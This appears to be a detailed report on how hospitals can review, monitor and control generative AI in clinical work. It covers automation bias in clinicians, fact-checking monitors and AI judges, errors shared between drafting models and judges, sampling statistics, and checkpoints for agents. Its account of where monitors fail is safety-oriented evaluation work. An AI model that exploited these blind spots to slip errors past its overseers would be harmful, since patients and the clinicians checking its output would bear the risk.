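Outside simulations, clinicians have left most drafted replies unused. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes several pilots of GPT-4 in working clinics. Clinicians used 12% of 21,323 drafts in one pilot and 20% of 9,621 in another. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 healthcare workers in New York used 19.4% of drafts between October 2023 and August 2024.

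A discarded draft can't hurt anyone, so low use offers some protection. Clinicians also seem to rewrite more in practice than Biro's physicians did. In a pilot by Afshar and colleagues (2024), which Hu and colleagues include, clinicians used 17.5% of the drafts but sent only 2.6% with little or no editing. In examples from another pilot, physicians kept the draft's pleasantries and rewrote its substance. This protection will probably shrink as drafts improve. In a follow-up to Afshar's pilot that added nurses, use doubled to 35.8%.

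It is doubtful that drafted replies save time once someone has checked them. In the pilot with 9,621 drafts, clinicians reported a lighter workload, but the time they spent reading and writing did not change. In a third pilot, physicians spent longer reading and sent longer replies, but the time they took to reply did not change. In New York, messages were answered 6.76% sooner, but the software had also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians, which concluded that editing a draft may take longer than writing the reply from scratch.

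AI saves time more consistently on notes than on inbox messages. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* pooled 17 studies that counted editing time, and 16 found that AI reduced documentation time. The exception was a study of inbox messages. A short reply is quick to write from scratch, so AI can save little time on it. If a clinic expects savings anyway, they will come mainly from clinicians checking drafts less.

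### When the model's advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the physicians.

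Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Only half the cases contained an error, so if the harm was limited to those cases, the gap in them was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the effect on those who did may have been larger still.

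Both groups had access to the model, so the trial can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. A simulation with 223 healthcare professionals suggests that it can be. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong AI recommendations pushed the participants' accuracy well below their unaided level.

Experience helps clinicians catch AI errors somewhat. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

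*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a less certain result from an experiment with live consultations. Thirteen Spanish family doctors interviewed simulated patients in 260 consultations, some with an assistant built on GPT-4o that displayed possible diagnoses. The assistant raised the share of consultations in which the doctor listed the right diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%. When the assistant's suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first choice matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8% if it was hidden, a difference that could be due to chance. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

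The 38.8% matters on its own because these doctors often made the same mistake as the model without having seen it, and a reviewer who would make a mistake unprompted is unlikely to catch it in a draft.

### The model alone and the clinician using it

In most of the trials described here, clinicians working with a model did not do better than the model alone, as they should if their review adds value. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared physicians who could use GPT-4 with physicians who had only their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* calls the results for the 50 physicians "sobering". Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave physicians the AI's opinion before or after they formed their own. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized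 Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave 97 clinicians, mostly kidney specialists, difficult cases with or without suggestions from GPT-5.

| Trial | Clinicians without the model | Clinicians with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 16 points above clinicians without it |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 90% |
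| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The trials measured different things, so only comparisons within a row mean much. In each row, clinicians lost some of the AI's benefit by not taking good advice. Bentegeac and colleagues counted 178 answers that the clinician first got wrong and GPT-5 got right. After seeing the suggestion, clinicians corrected 85 and left 93 wrong. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists who gained nothing on average from an AI model that outperformed most of them, because they gave its readings too little weight.

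*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* reports that Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern across 106 experiments, not all of them medical. People working with AI usually did better than people working alone, but on average did slightly worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

Still, reviewers can add to a draft as well as accept or reject it. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), 101 US generalist physicians wrote management plans for cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but the plans still scored below those of many AI systems alone. The physicians exchanged only 1.8 messages with the model on average and left out many of its good suggestions. If they had added everything it suggested to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians'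 and the model's. The physicians evidently knew things that the model had left out, so reviewers may contribute more by looking for what is missing from a draft than by looking for something to veto.

How many errors clinicians can catch depends on the task. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested two groups of physicians and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 40 cases. Before the physicians saw the model's answers, there was no case that the model got wrong and most physicians in either group got right. In four cases, the model and most physicians in both groups were wrong. On a set of cases like this one, a typical reviewer could have introduced errors into the model's answers but not corrected any.

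But these cases are written for the experiment. They already include the relevant facts, and the reviewer can't call anyone to learn more. The trials are therefore weak evidence against review by the patient's own team, who may know things that aren't in the record.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Part of the explanation is **anchoring**, in which a first impression pulls later judgments towards it. A clinician who edits a draft reply can start from its answer instead of first working out what is wrong with the patient. Reading order matters for the same reason. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, four of eight clinicians who used AI chart summaries said they read the summary before reviewing the record themselves, so they began their review with an idea of what the record contained.

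When errors are rare, reviewers come to expect none. In Dratsch's study, ten good suggestions were enough for radiologists to form this expectation before the wrong ones started. As a drafting tool improves, reviewers therefore get less practice at finding errors and have less reason to look for them.

Time pressure probably makes this worse. The MedPath registration for Qazi's trial lists high patient volume, fatigue and financial incentives as things that can increase automation bias, but the trial didn't vary any of them. Its physicians had more than twelve minutes per case, while a clinician with a full inbox may have less than one minute per reply.

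**Omissions**, like the missing ibuprofen, don't show in the draft. As Wu and colleagues put it, "a trusted answer that is incomplete looks identical to one that is comprehensive", and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors they found in AI advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also cites evidence that people defer more to software as its output becomes harder to verify, which suggests that reviewers check drafts less when checking takes more work.

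### From the experiment to the clinic

These miss rates don't apply directly to a clinic. The experimenters made errors common: four of 18 replies in Biro's study, half the cases for Qazi's treatment group, and 12 of 40 mammograms in Dratsch's study. Volunteers who know they are being studied may also read more carefully than usual. Both factors suggest that the experiments understate how often busy clinicians miss an error.

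Other differences suggest that fewer errors reach patients in practice than the experiments imply. Researchers choose errors that will test people, whereas some real errors are as obvious as "patient reports no fun". Real clinicians can open the chart, ask a colleague or phone the patient. They also discard most drafted replies, which the physicians in Biro's study had no particular reason to do. Later safeguards, such as a pharmacist's check, can catch an error that the reviewer missed.

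A hospital would have to measure its own reviewers to learn how many dangerous drafts reach patients, because the two-thirds figure may not apply there. It should not assume that a clinician's approval removes most errors, since physicians in a quiet simulation, where more than a fifth of the drafts contained errors, missed most of them. In Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems*, Danielle Bitterman, who was senior author on Chen's study, said that a human in the loop is essential but "isn't a single solution".

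### Ways to make review work better

#### Links to sources

Linking each sentence to its source passage makes checking quicker and works best for simple facts. A cardiologist who clicks on "denies swelling" and hears the patient describe swollen ankles will fix the note. But a link can also make a wrong claim more convincing.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions, then saw answers from a system built on Llama-4 Scout, with links to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians judged whether each source supported the system's answer and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

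In 48 of the decisions, the physician had been right and the system was wrong. Physicians who saw no support for the wrong answer in the system's sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a source supported the wrong answer kept their own in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the supportive sources at random, so the cases where a source seemed to support the wrong answer may have been harder. Even so, some physicians gave up correct answers after reading the sources.

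Other ways of showing a model's reasoning have had mixed results. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians misplaced their trust less often when they could see OpenAI's o3 using tools than with a model that only reasoned. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased advice. Links in a draft also cannot lead clinicians to information the draft has left out.

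#### Highlighted uncertainty

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 follow-up to the Pakistan trial, gave 72 AI-trained physicians ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, with deliberate errors in three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, plus a score and a traffic light for each case. The light was based on ratings from three models from different families. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher, though the true difference could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

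This is the most encouraging result for highlighting, partly because it needs no extra effort from the reviewer. It also shifts some of the work of catching errors to the models that set the light. If they miss an error, the reviewer sees a green light, which may be worse than seeing no light. AI judges are poor at spotting omissions, so a draft that leaves out the ibuprofen could easily get a green light.

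#### Planted test errors

A hospital can also test its own reviewers as Biro did, by slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many they catch. Airports use a similar system for screeners, projecting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of bags. Suppose a pharmacist reviews 240 proposed renewals each shift, and the software plants two unsafe ones each time. After 60 shifts, the hospital would have 120 tests. If the pharmacist caught 80% of the planted errors, their true catch rate would probably be between 73% and 87%.

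Planted errors also give reviewers practice and make errors less rare. The software must withdraw each planted error before it can reach a patient, even if the reviewer approves it. The test measures only how well reviewers catch the kinds of errors the hospital plants, so a high score on wrong doses does not show whether a pharmacist would notice a missing drug.

#### Training

Twenty hours of AI training did not stop the physicians in Qazi's trial from following bad advice. The training may have made the bad advice less damaging, but the trial can't show this because every participant had taken the course. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a separate trial of 60 physicians with AI training, has the same limitation. Bentegeac and colleagues report that physicians with access to a model scored 71.4%, while those without it scored 42.6%.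 This is a large benefit from access among trained physicians, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

### Letting the clinician go first

The remaining remedy is to have the clinician reach a conclusion or write the note before the model checks it for problems. This should weaken anchoring, because the clinician has already committed to a view.

Experimental evidence for having clinicians answer before they see the AI's output is mixed. Everett and colleagues found slightly higher accuracy when physicians saw the AI's opinion first. In the nephrology trial, clinicians answered before seeing GPT-5's suggestions, and a wrong suggestion turned a right answer into a wrong one in only 1 of 69 cases. But the 69 appear to include every answer that clinicians first got right, whether or not GPT-5 agreed, so the figure understates how persuasive its wrong suggestions were. Chanda's physicians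 also answered first, and they gave up 17 of 48 correct answers when the system wrongly disagreed. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician or the AI handed the task to the other.

The largest tests in real clinics come from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Its first AI assistant commented on a visit only when a clinician asked. The next version, AI Consult, comments without being asked while the clinician fills in the record, and raises a red alert when something looks wrong or harmful. The clinician can accept, change or ignore the advice.

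Korom and colleagues, in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), studied nearly 40,000 visits across 15 clinics, with some clinicians randomly assigned to use AI Consult. Clinicians with the tool kept more complete records and made fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. The study measured quality of care and did not establish whether patients recovered better. UCSF's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* lists OpenAI as a funder.

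In a randomised trial with independent researchers, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, a tool that used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. Clinical officers train for three years and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the result was compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher.

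Reviewers who compared 2,000 visits found more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. So the tool improved clinicians' decisions without a detectable effect on patients' recovery, perhaps because most people who visit such clinics get better anyway. Serious harm was even rarer than failure to recover, and Agweyu and colleagues note that detecting modest differences in it could take more than 100,000 patients.

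The red alerts also show that changing the order doesn't remove the need for someone to act on a check. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of them and rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4%.

Under the same arrangement, the cardiologist would write the note for the woman with heart failure, and software would compare it with the recording and flag the ibuprofen. This would lose much of the time a scribe saves. It would also work only if the software had the recording. AI Consult, for example, can comment only on what the clinician has typed.

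## Whether outputs can be monitored at scale

Yeh and colleagues report that clinicians at Duke ran 80,465 tasks in Scout, the health system's record-search tool, in the eleven months to August 2026. That is too many for people to check individually. A hospital in that position can have clinicians review a sample, use software to check every output, or watch for signs of trouble in the clinic. Each method finds some kinds of error much better than others.

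### How much a random sample can find

If 0.1% of drafts contain a serious error, each draft has a 99.9% chance of being free of one. The chance that 200 randomly chosen drafts are all free of serious errors is 0.999 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 82%. A reviewer who reads those 200 drafts therefore finds at least one serious error with a probability of only

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%.

If the software drafted 8,000 replies a day, as it might at Emory, it would meanwhile make about eight serious errors every day.

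A clean sample does put a limit on how bad the system can be. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n drafts are all sound is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one at which such a sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 200 clean drafts, the error rate could still be as high as 1.5%, fifteen times the rate in the example. Lowering this limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean drafts, or 250 hours of reading at five minutes each.

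During a trial of Scout in late 2025, Duke's manual review of 187 claims in its answers found no fabrications. That is a good result, but the rule still puts the upper limit at 1.6% of claims. At that rate, an answer with 20 claims would have a 28% chance of containing at least one fabrication. The true rate may well be far lower, but a sample of 187 claims is too small to show that. The rule also assumes that each check is independent, but claims from the same answer are often wrong together.

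It also assumes that the reader recognises every error, but the physicians in Biro's experiment missed two-thirds of the flawed replies. A reader who missed errors at that rate would have about a 6% chance of finding a serious error in the 200 drafts, rather than 18%, and would need 9,000 clean drafts to reach the 0.1% limit.

Random samples are useful for estimating how often common errors occur, but they give poor early warning of rare ones. Two reviewers working full shifts could read about 200 drafts a day, and after 15 days they would have a 95% chance of having read at least one draft with a serious error. By then the software would have written 120,000 drafts, some 120 of them with serious errors. A rise in the error rate is even harder to detect. If the rate doubled, a sample of 3,000 drafts would contain about six serious errors instead of three, but chance alone produces six or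 more about 8% of the time when the rate hasn't changed.

### Looking where errors are likely

Reviewers can find more errors by choosing drafts that are likely to be wrong. *Beyond Time Saved*, an October 2026 framework for evaluating AI documentation, suggests that clinicians should routinely check notes from first consultations, serious diagnoses and conversations with families. It also suggests that they should write their own brief version before reading the AI's for about 1 note in 20. This takes longer than proofreading, but it can expose an omission if the clinician remembers what the draft left out.

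Software can help choose which outputs people review. *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review* proposes comparing transcripts from different speech-recognition models and sending people the ones on which the models disagree. If one model transcribes a word as "ibuprofen" and another transcribes it as something else, someone should listen to the recording. The method doesn't need a correct transcript for comparison, but it can't catch mistakes that every model makes or anything the patient said after the recording stopped.

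Targeting review at risky visits can make it much more likely to find serious errors. For example, if the overall serious error rate is 0.1%, and the tenth of visits that are risky, because the patient takes many drugs or the room is noisy, produce half of the serious errors, then the rate for those visits is 0.5%. A sample of 200 drafts from risky visits would include at least one serious error 63% of the time, compared with 18% for a random sample of the same size.

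But a sample of only the riskiest tenth of visits doesn't represent the clinic. Its error rate is five times the true one, and it leaves out the other nine-tenths of visits, where half of the serious errors occur. If the hospital gets better at picking risky visits, the measured error rate will rise even though the drafts are no worse. The usual correction is to sample both groups and weight each group's error rate by its share of visits. With errors in 0.5% of risky drafts and 0.06% of the rest, the overall rate is 0.1 × 0.5% + 0.9 × 0.06%, or about 0.1%. A hospital that reads only the drafts its monitor has flagged can't make this correction, because it doesn't learn which errors the monitor missed.

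### How software checks a draft

An automated monitor can read every draft, so accuracy limits it more than time does. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe a monitor, built at Stanford, that compares text with a patient's record. For a summary about the woman with heart failure, it would work like this:

1. **Splitting.** A language model breaks the summary into short claims. "She takes furosemide for heart failure and has healthy kidneys" becomes three: that she takes furosemide, that she takes it for heart failure, and that her kidneys are healthy.
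2. **Retrieving.** The software has already broken her record into facts in the same way. For each claim, it searches them and collects the most relevant, up to 50 in the best set-up.
3. **Judging.** A language model compares the claim with those facts. It labels the claim "supported", "not supported" if the facts contradict it or back only part of it, or "not addressed" if they don't mention the matter.
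4. **Reporting.** The software counts the labels and gives a reason for each, so that a clinician can go straight to the doubtful claims.

One AI-written summary in the study stated that a patient needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. The nursing notes showed that the tube was for a procedure, and VeriFact labelled the claim "not supported". A hurried reader could easily have missed the error because the patient did have septic shock.

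The team tested VeriFact on two summaries of each of 100 patients' hospital stays, one written by a clinician and one by Llama 3.1 70B, which also did VeriFact's splitting and judging. To establish the right answers, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements, with three clinicians labelling each one. Each label took nearly two and a half minutes on average, which is why hospitals would like software to do the work.

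In the AI-written summaries, VeriFact matched the clinicians' final answer for 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of single claims. HLTH (2026) reports 93.2% for the version published later. Clinicians agreed with one another at most 88.5% of the time, and Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. The comparison favors VeriFact, because they scored it against a majority vote with disputes settled, and a single clinician would also match a majority vote more often than they would match another clinician.

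The overall figure also mostly reflects easy cases. Most statements in the AI-written summaries had clear support in the record, so even a monitor that approved everything would have scored fairly well. When at least one clinician called a claim "not supported", the clinicians agreed only 34% of the time. Looking only at those claims selects for disagreement, but they are also the ones a monitor is meant to find.

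VeriFact depended heavily on its search. Agreement was 72.8% when it retrieved five facts per sentence and 92.7% when it retrieved 50. Chung and colleagues also expect it to do worse on drafts that a clinician has edited, because the clinician may add something that isn't in the record. If the cardiologist corrected the note by adding ibuprofen, the monitor might flag the correction.

### Software that gives marks

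Other monitors score a summary as a whole. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same patient notes, summaries and scoring guide as seven physicians. The guide has nine items, such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation, most scored from 1 to 5. OpenAI's o3-mini came closest to the physicians. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it reached 0.818 on 40 test summaries and 0.710 on a second task. It took 22 seconds and cost 5 cents per summary, while the physicians took about ten minutes.

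That agreement came from comparing the median of seven runs with the median of the seven physicians' scores, which smooths out odd results. The statistic also measures consistency, so a judge that always gave one point too many could still do well. o3-mini typically matched the physicians' score or exceeded it by a point. This would have little effect on a hospital's comparison of two products, but if the hospital blocked every summary scoring below 3, some bad summaries would get a 3 and pass.

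Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) got worse results with German clinical text in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*. They tested six open-weight models, which hospitals can run on their own computers. The models found between 13% and 90% of the harmful errors in letters to cancer patients, depending on the model and its instructions. The best set-up missed 10% of the major and critical errors, with a plausible range of 5% to 18%, and raised many false alarms. A reasoning version of the same model raised fewer false alarms but found only 62% of the errors.

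The model that Pakull and colleagues chose as a judge also rated accuracy more generously than the experts did, and all six models tended to favour AI-written text. In one set of comparisons, experts preferred the human-written discharge summary 84.6% of the time, while the judge preferred it 66.3% of the time. Pakull and colleagues would use such models to choose drafts for clinicians to check, but not to approve drafts without a clinician's review. The best commercial models in late 2026 are stronger than these six and would probably find more errors, but European privacy rules restrict sending patients' records to outside companies.

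AI judges seem to do better on narrow questions. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a September 2026 study of patients' questions about surgery, a model sorted an AI system's answers into four categories and agreed with physicians on 93.1% of the answers. But *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that most of the evidence on AI judges comes from archived cases, and suggests trying a monitor in a shadow deployment first.

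### What the flags would cost

Take 10,000 notes, of which 1% contain a serious error, and a monitor with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It flags 90% of the faulty notes and passes 95% of the sound ones:

| | Faulty notes | Sound notes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Passed | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged notes, or 15%, are actually faulty, but checking them is still a good use of clinicians' time. Spending five minutes on each flagged note takes 49 hours, or about six eight-hour shifts, and could uncover 90 of the 100 faulty notes. Reading all 10,000 notes would take 104 shifts. Reviewers who spent six shifts on a random sample would find about six faulty notes.

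The people who check the flags are the weak point. They would see five or six false alarms for every real error, and might start to dismiss flags without looking properly. If they wrongly dismissed a third of the real ones, 40 of the 100 faulty notes would get through. Showing the doubtful claim beside the relevant passage from the record would help. If that cut each check to thirty seconds, one person could check all 585 flags in under five hours.

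How much staff can trust a flag also depends on how common errors are. The table applies the same monitor to 10,000 notes at three error rates. The first rate, 5.3%, is the share of drafts in which Taylor reported a potentially serious error at Davis in 2024.

| Notes with a serious error | Flags | Real flags | Share of flags that are real | Faulty notes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3% | about 950 | 477 | 50% | 53 |
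| 1% | 585 | 90 | 15% | 10 |
| 0.1% | about 510 | 9 | 2% | 1 |

When the drafting tool's error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the hospital's review workload hardly falls, but the share of flags that are real errors drops from one in every six or seven to less than one in fifty. At some point the hospital would do better with a less sensitive monitor that raises fewer false alarms.

A specificity of 95% per note is also hard to reach, because the monitor checks many claims in each note. If a note has 30 claims and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of sound claims, it will flag 26% of the sound notes, or nearly 2,600 out of 9,900. To keep that share at 5%, it could wrongly flag no more than about one sound claim in 600. A vendor that quotes accuracy per claim therefore gives the hospital little idea of how many notes its staff will have to check.

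### What a monitor misses

VeriFact can easily miss errors already in the record, like the invented aspirin allergy, because it treats the record as true. Chung and colleagues point out that records also contain misdiagnoses and outdated text.

A monitor that checks only the claims in a draft also misses **omissions**. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes one way to catch them, in which a jury of language models checks whether a summary contains certain key facts. Models are better at answering these yes-or-no questions than at searching for whatever might be missing. A hospital could require every heart failure note to state whether the patient takes painkillers, but, as with fixed rules for agents, someone has to think of each requirement in advance.

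**Faults that the monitor shares with the drafting tool** are the hardest to measure. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, where random guessing would give 33%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities increased. ARPA-H requires ADVOCATE's supervisor to be trained separately from its agents, but these findings suggest that this should reduce shared faults without eliminating them.

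These tests used general questions, and fact-checking against a record may produce less overlap in errors because the record contains the answer. But errors also overlap when models judge claims. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims. Reading the models' internal signals instead of their answers lowered this to 9.1%, because the readings were more accurate, not because the errors were more independent.

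Adding more AI judges doesn't always help. In one of Croxford's examples, o3-mini flagged that a summary placed an event at the wrong time and scored the summary's organisation 3 out of 5, the same as the physicians. When several copies of o3-mini discussed the same summary, two of them praised its chronological order and the group's final score was 5.

Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of model and judge against answers known to be right. A hospital would do this by having clinicians read some of the notes that the monitor passed. In the example, only 10 of the 9,415 passed notes are faulty, so a random sample of 200 would include at least one of them only 19% of the time. The hospital could measure what the monitor misses with much less work by planting known errors, as it might to test its reviewers, but only for the kinds of error that somebody thinks to plant.

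### When the software changes

Predictive tools such as readmission models learn from past patients and drift, becoming less accurate as new patients come to differ from them. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) argues that this doesn't describe language models well, because they don't learn one task from a fixed set of inputs and outcomes. Their performance varies more with how people word their prompts, what has changed in medicine and where the hospital uses the models.

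A hospital can itself change an AI tool's answers, even if the model stays the same. Between May and July 2026, Duke replaced the option to search a patient's whole record with Scout with a two-year window, so an answer that relied on a three-year-old scan could have changed.

Changes made by the model's supplier are harder to anticipate. The FDA noted in 2024 that companies building devices on another company's model may have little control over the model or knowledge of its data. Under the agency's guidance on off-the-shelf software, the device maker is still responsible for safety. An update can improve a model's average performance but make it worse at one task, for instance by producing shorter notes that omit over-the-counter drugs.

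The best way to catch this is to run the old and new versions on the same cases. For example, a hospital might keep 300 recorded visits with agreed answers and find that, after an update, 12 notes that used to pass now fail and 3 that used to fail now pass. If the update had made no real difference, the 15 changes should split roughly evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would happen only 3.5% of the time. The same net rise of nine failures between two different samples of 300 visits would be much weaker evidence, because one sample might contain harder visits. Since a model can give different outputs for the same input, the hospital also needs to rerun the old version a few times to learn how many results change without an update.

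Frequent testing produces false alarms. A hospital that tested every night and investigated any result that had less than a 5% probability of arising by chance would investigate about 18 times a year even if performance never changed. Dolin and colleagues argue for statistically sound tests that need few expert labels, in place of monitoring that is often manual, sporadic and reactive. A fixed set of cases also goes out of date as new drugs and new kinds of patient arrive. Passing all 300 cases shows only that the failure rate on similar visits is probably below 1%, by the rule of three.

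The monitor may run on a supplier's model too, so *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* recommends recording its version and revalidating it periodically. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a rise in flags comes from the drafts or the monitor. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overstates the accuracy of weaker models and understates the accuracy of stronger ones, sometimes marking their correct answers wrong. A hospital that upgraded its drafting tool but kept an old monitor could therefore see more flags and conclude that the drafts had got worse.

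No hospital could keep a separate set of test cases for each of the 46,485 different prompts that Duke's users wrote. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* proposes monitoring the abilities that many tasks rely on. A hospital might test whether the model can put events in order or copy a dose correctly, and treat a failure as a warning about every task that needs that ability. Duke took the same approach to Scout's dose errors, with a fix that covered every task.

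Averages can also hide a change that affects few patients. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) warns that a system's overall accuracy can stay stable while it underperforms for some ethnic groups. If 5% of patients need an interpreter and the error rate in their notes rises from 1% to 5%, the overall rate only rises from 1% to 1.2%. To notice the change, the hospital has to measure the error rate for those patients separately.

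### Signals from everyday use

Clinics also produce signs of trouble without any special testing:

| Signal | When it arrives | What it shows best | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits to drafts | Within minutes or hours | Frequent, visible faults | Changes of style; reviewers who stop reading |
| Complaints | Days to months later | Errors that annoy or alarm people | Most people don't complain, and nobody complains about an omission they haven't noticed |
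| Incident reports | Days to months later | How a serious error happened | Staff may not report it or connect it to a draft |
| Patient outcomes | Weeks to years later | Whether patients came to harm | Many other causes; care at other organisations |

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) examines when data that a system produces in ordinary use can support claims about how well it works. Edits are a good test case, because a fall in edits could mean that the drafts have improved or that clinicians have stopped reading them. A hospital can tell which by having someone else read a sample of the unedited drafts. It also helps to count edits to drugs, doses and diagnoses separately from changes of wording.

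Patients are an underused source of complaints, since they can spot errors in their notes, such as a grandmother's cancer recorded as their mother's. *Beyond Time Saved* recommends asking them a few standard questions about their notes, which would reach people who would never write in. Incident reports are rarer but usually explain more, because somebody has investigated what happened. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) considers complaints and serious incidents unlikely to be enough on their own for generative AI.

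Patient outcomes matter most but take the longest to interpret. If errors in notes raised readmissions from 20% to 21%, a hospital would need about 25,000 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Many patients also go to another hospital when something goes wrong, and organisations often don't share data.

The signals are more useful together. If clinicians make fewer edits to drug lists while pharmacists phone more often about wrong doses, the clinicians have probably stopped reading carefully. If edits, flags and calls all rise in the week after a supplier's update, the hospital should suspect the update first.

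## Where a person can stop an agent

Edits, complaints and patient outcomes reveal a problem only after it has happened, which is too late if the patient has taken a wrong dose. Hospitals therefore need methods for stopping an agent partway through a task, and the right method depends on what the agent is about to do.

### How errors add up over several steps

To double the furosemide for the woman with heart failure, an agent has to read her weights, look up her kidney results, choose a dose, replace the prescription, message her and book a blood test. Suppose this takes 20 steps and the agent has a 1% chance of an error at each, however the other steps went. The chance of at least one error is then

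1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%.

Fewer tasks contain an error when errors share a cause. In the extreme case, one mistake, such as opening the wrong patient's chart, causes all the errors in a task, so 1% of tasks go wrong at every step and the other 99% have no errors. The average is still 0.2 errors per task, but the hospital could prevent nearly all of them by checking the patient's identity at the start. If errors are independent, the hospital needs checks throughout the task.

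One error can also cause others. For example, a misread potassium result can lead to a wrong dose, a wrong message and a wrong date for the next test. This doesn't change the 18%, which depends only on how often a first error occurs, but it makes the faulty tasks worse. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), an online guide for academic medical centres, warns that such errors spread when several agents work in a chain, because each treats the previous one's output as authoritative.

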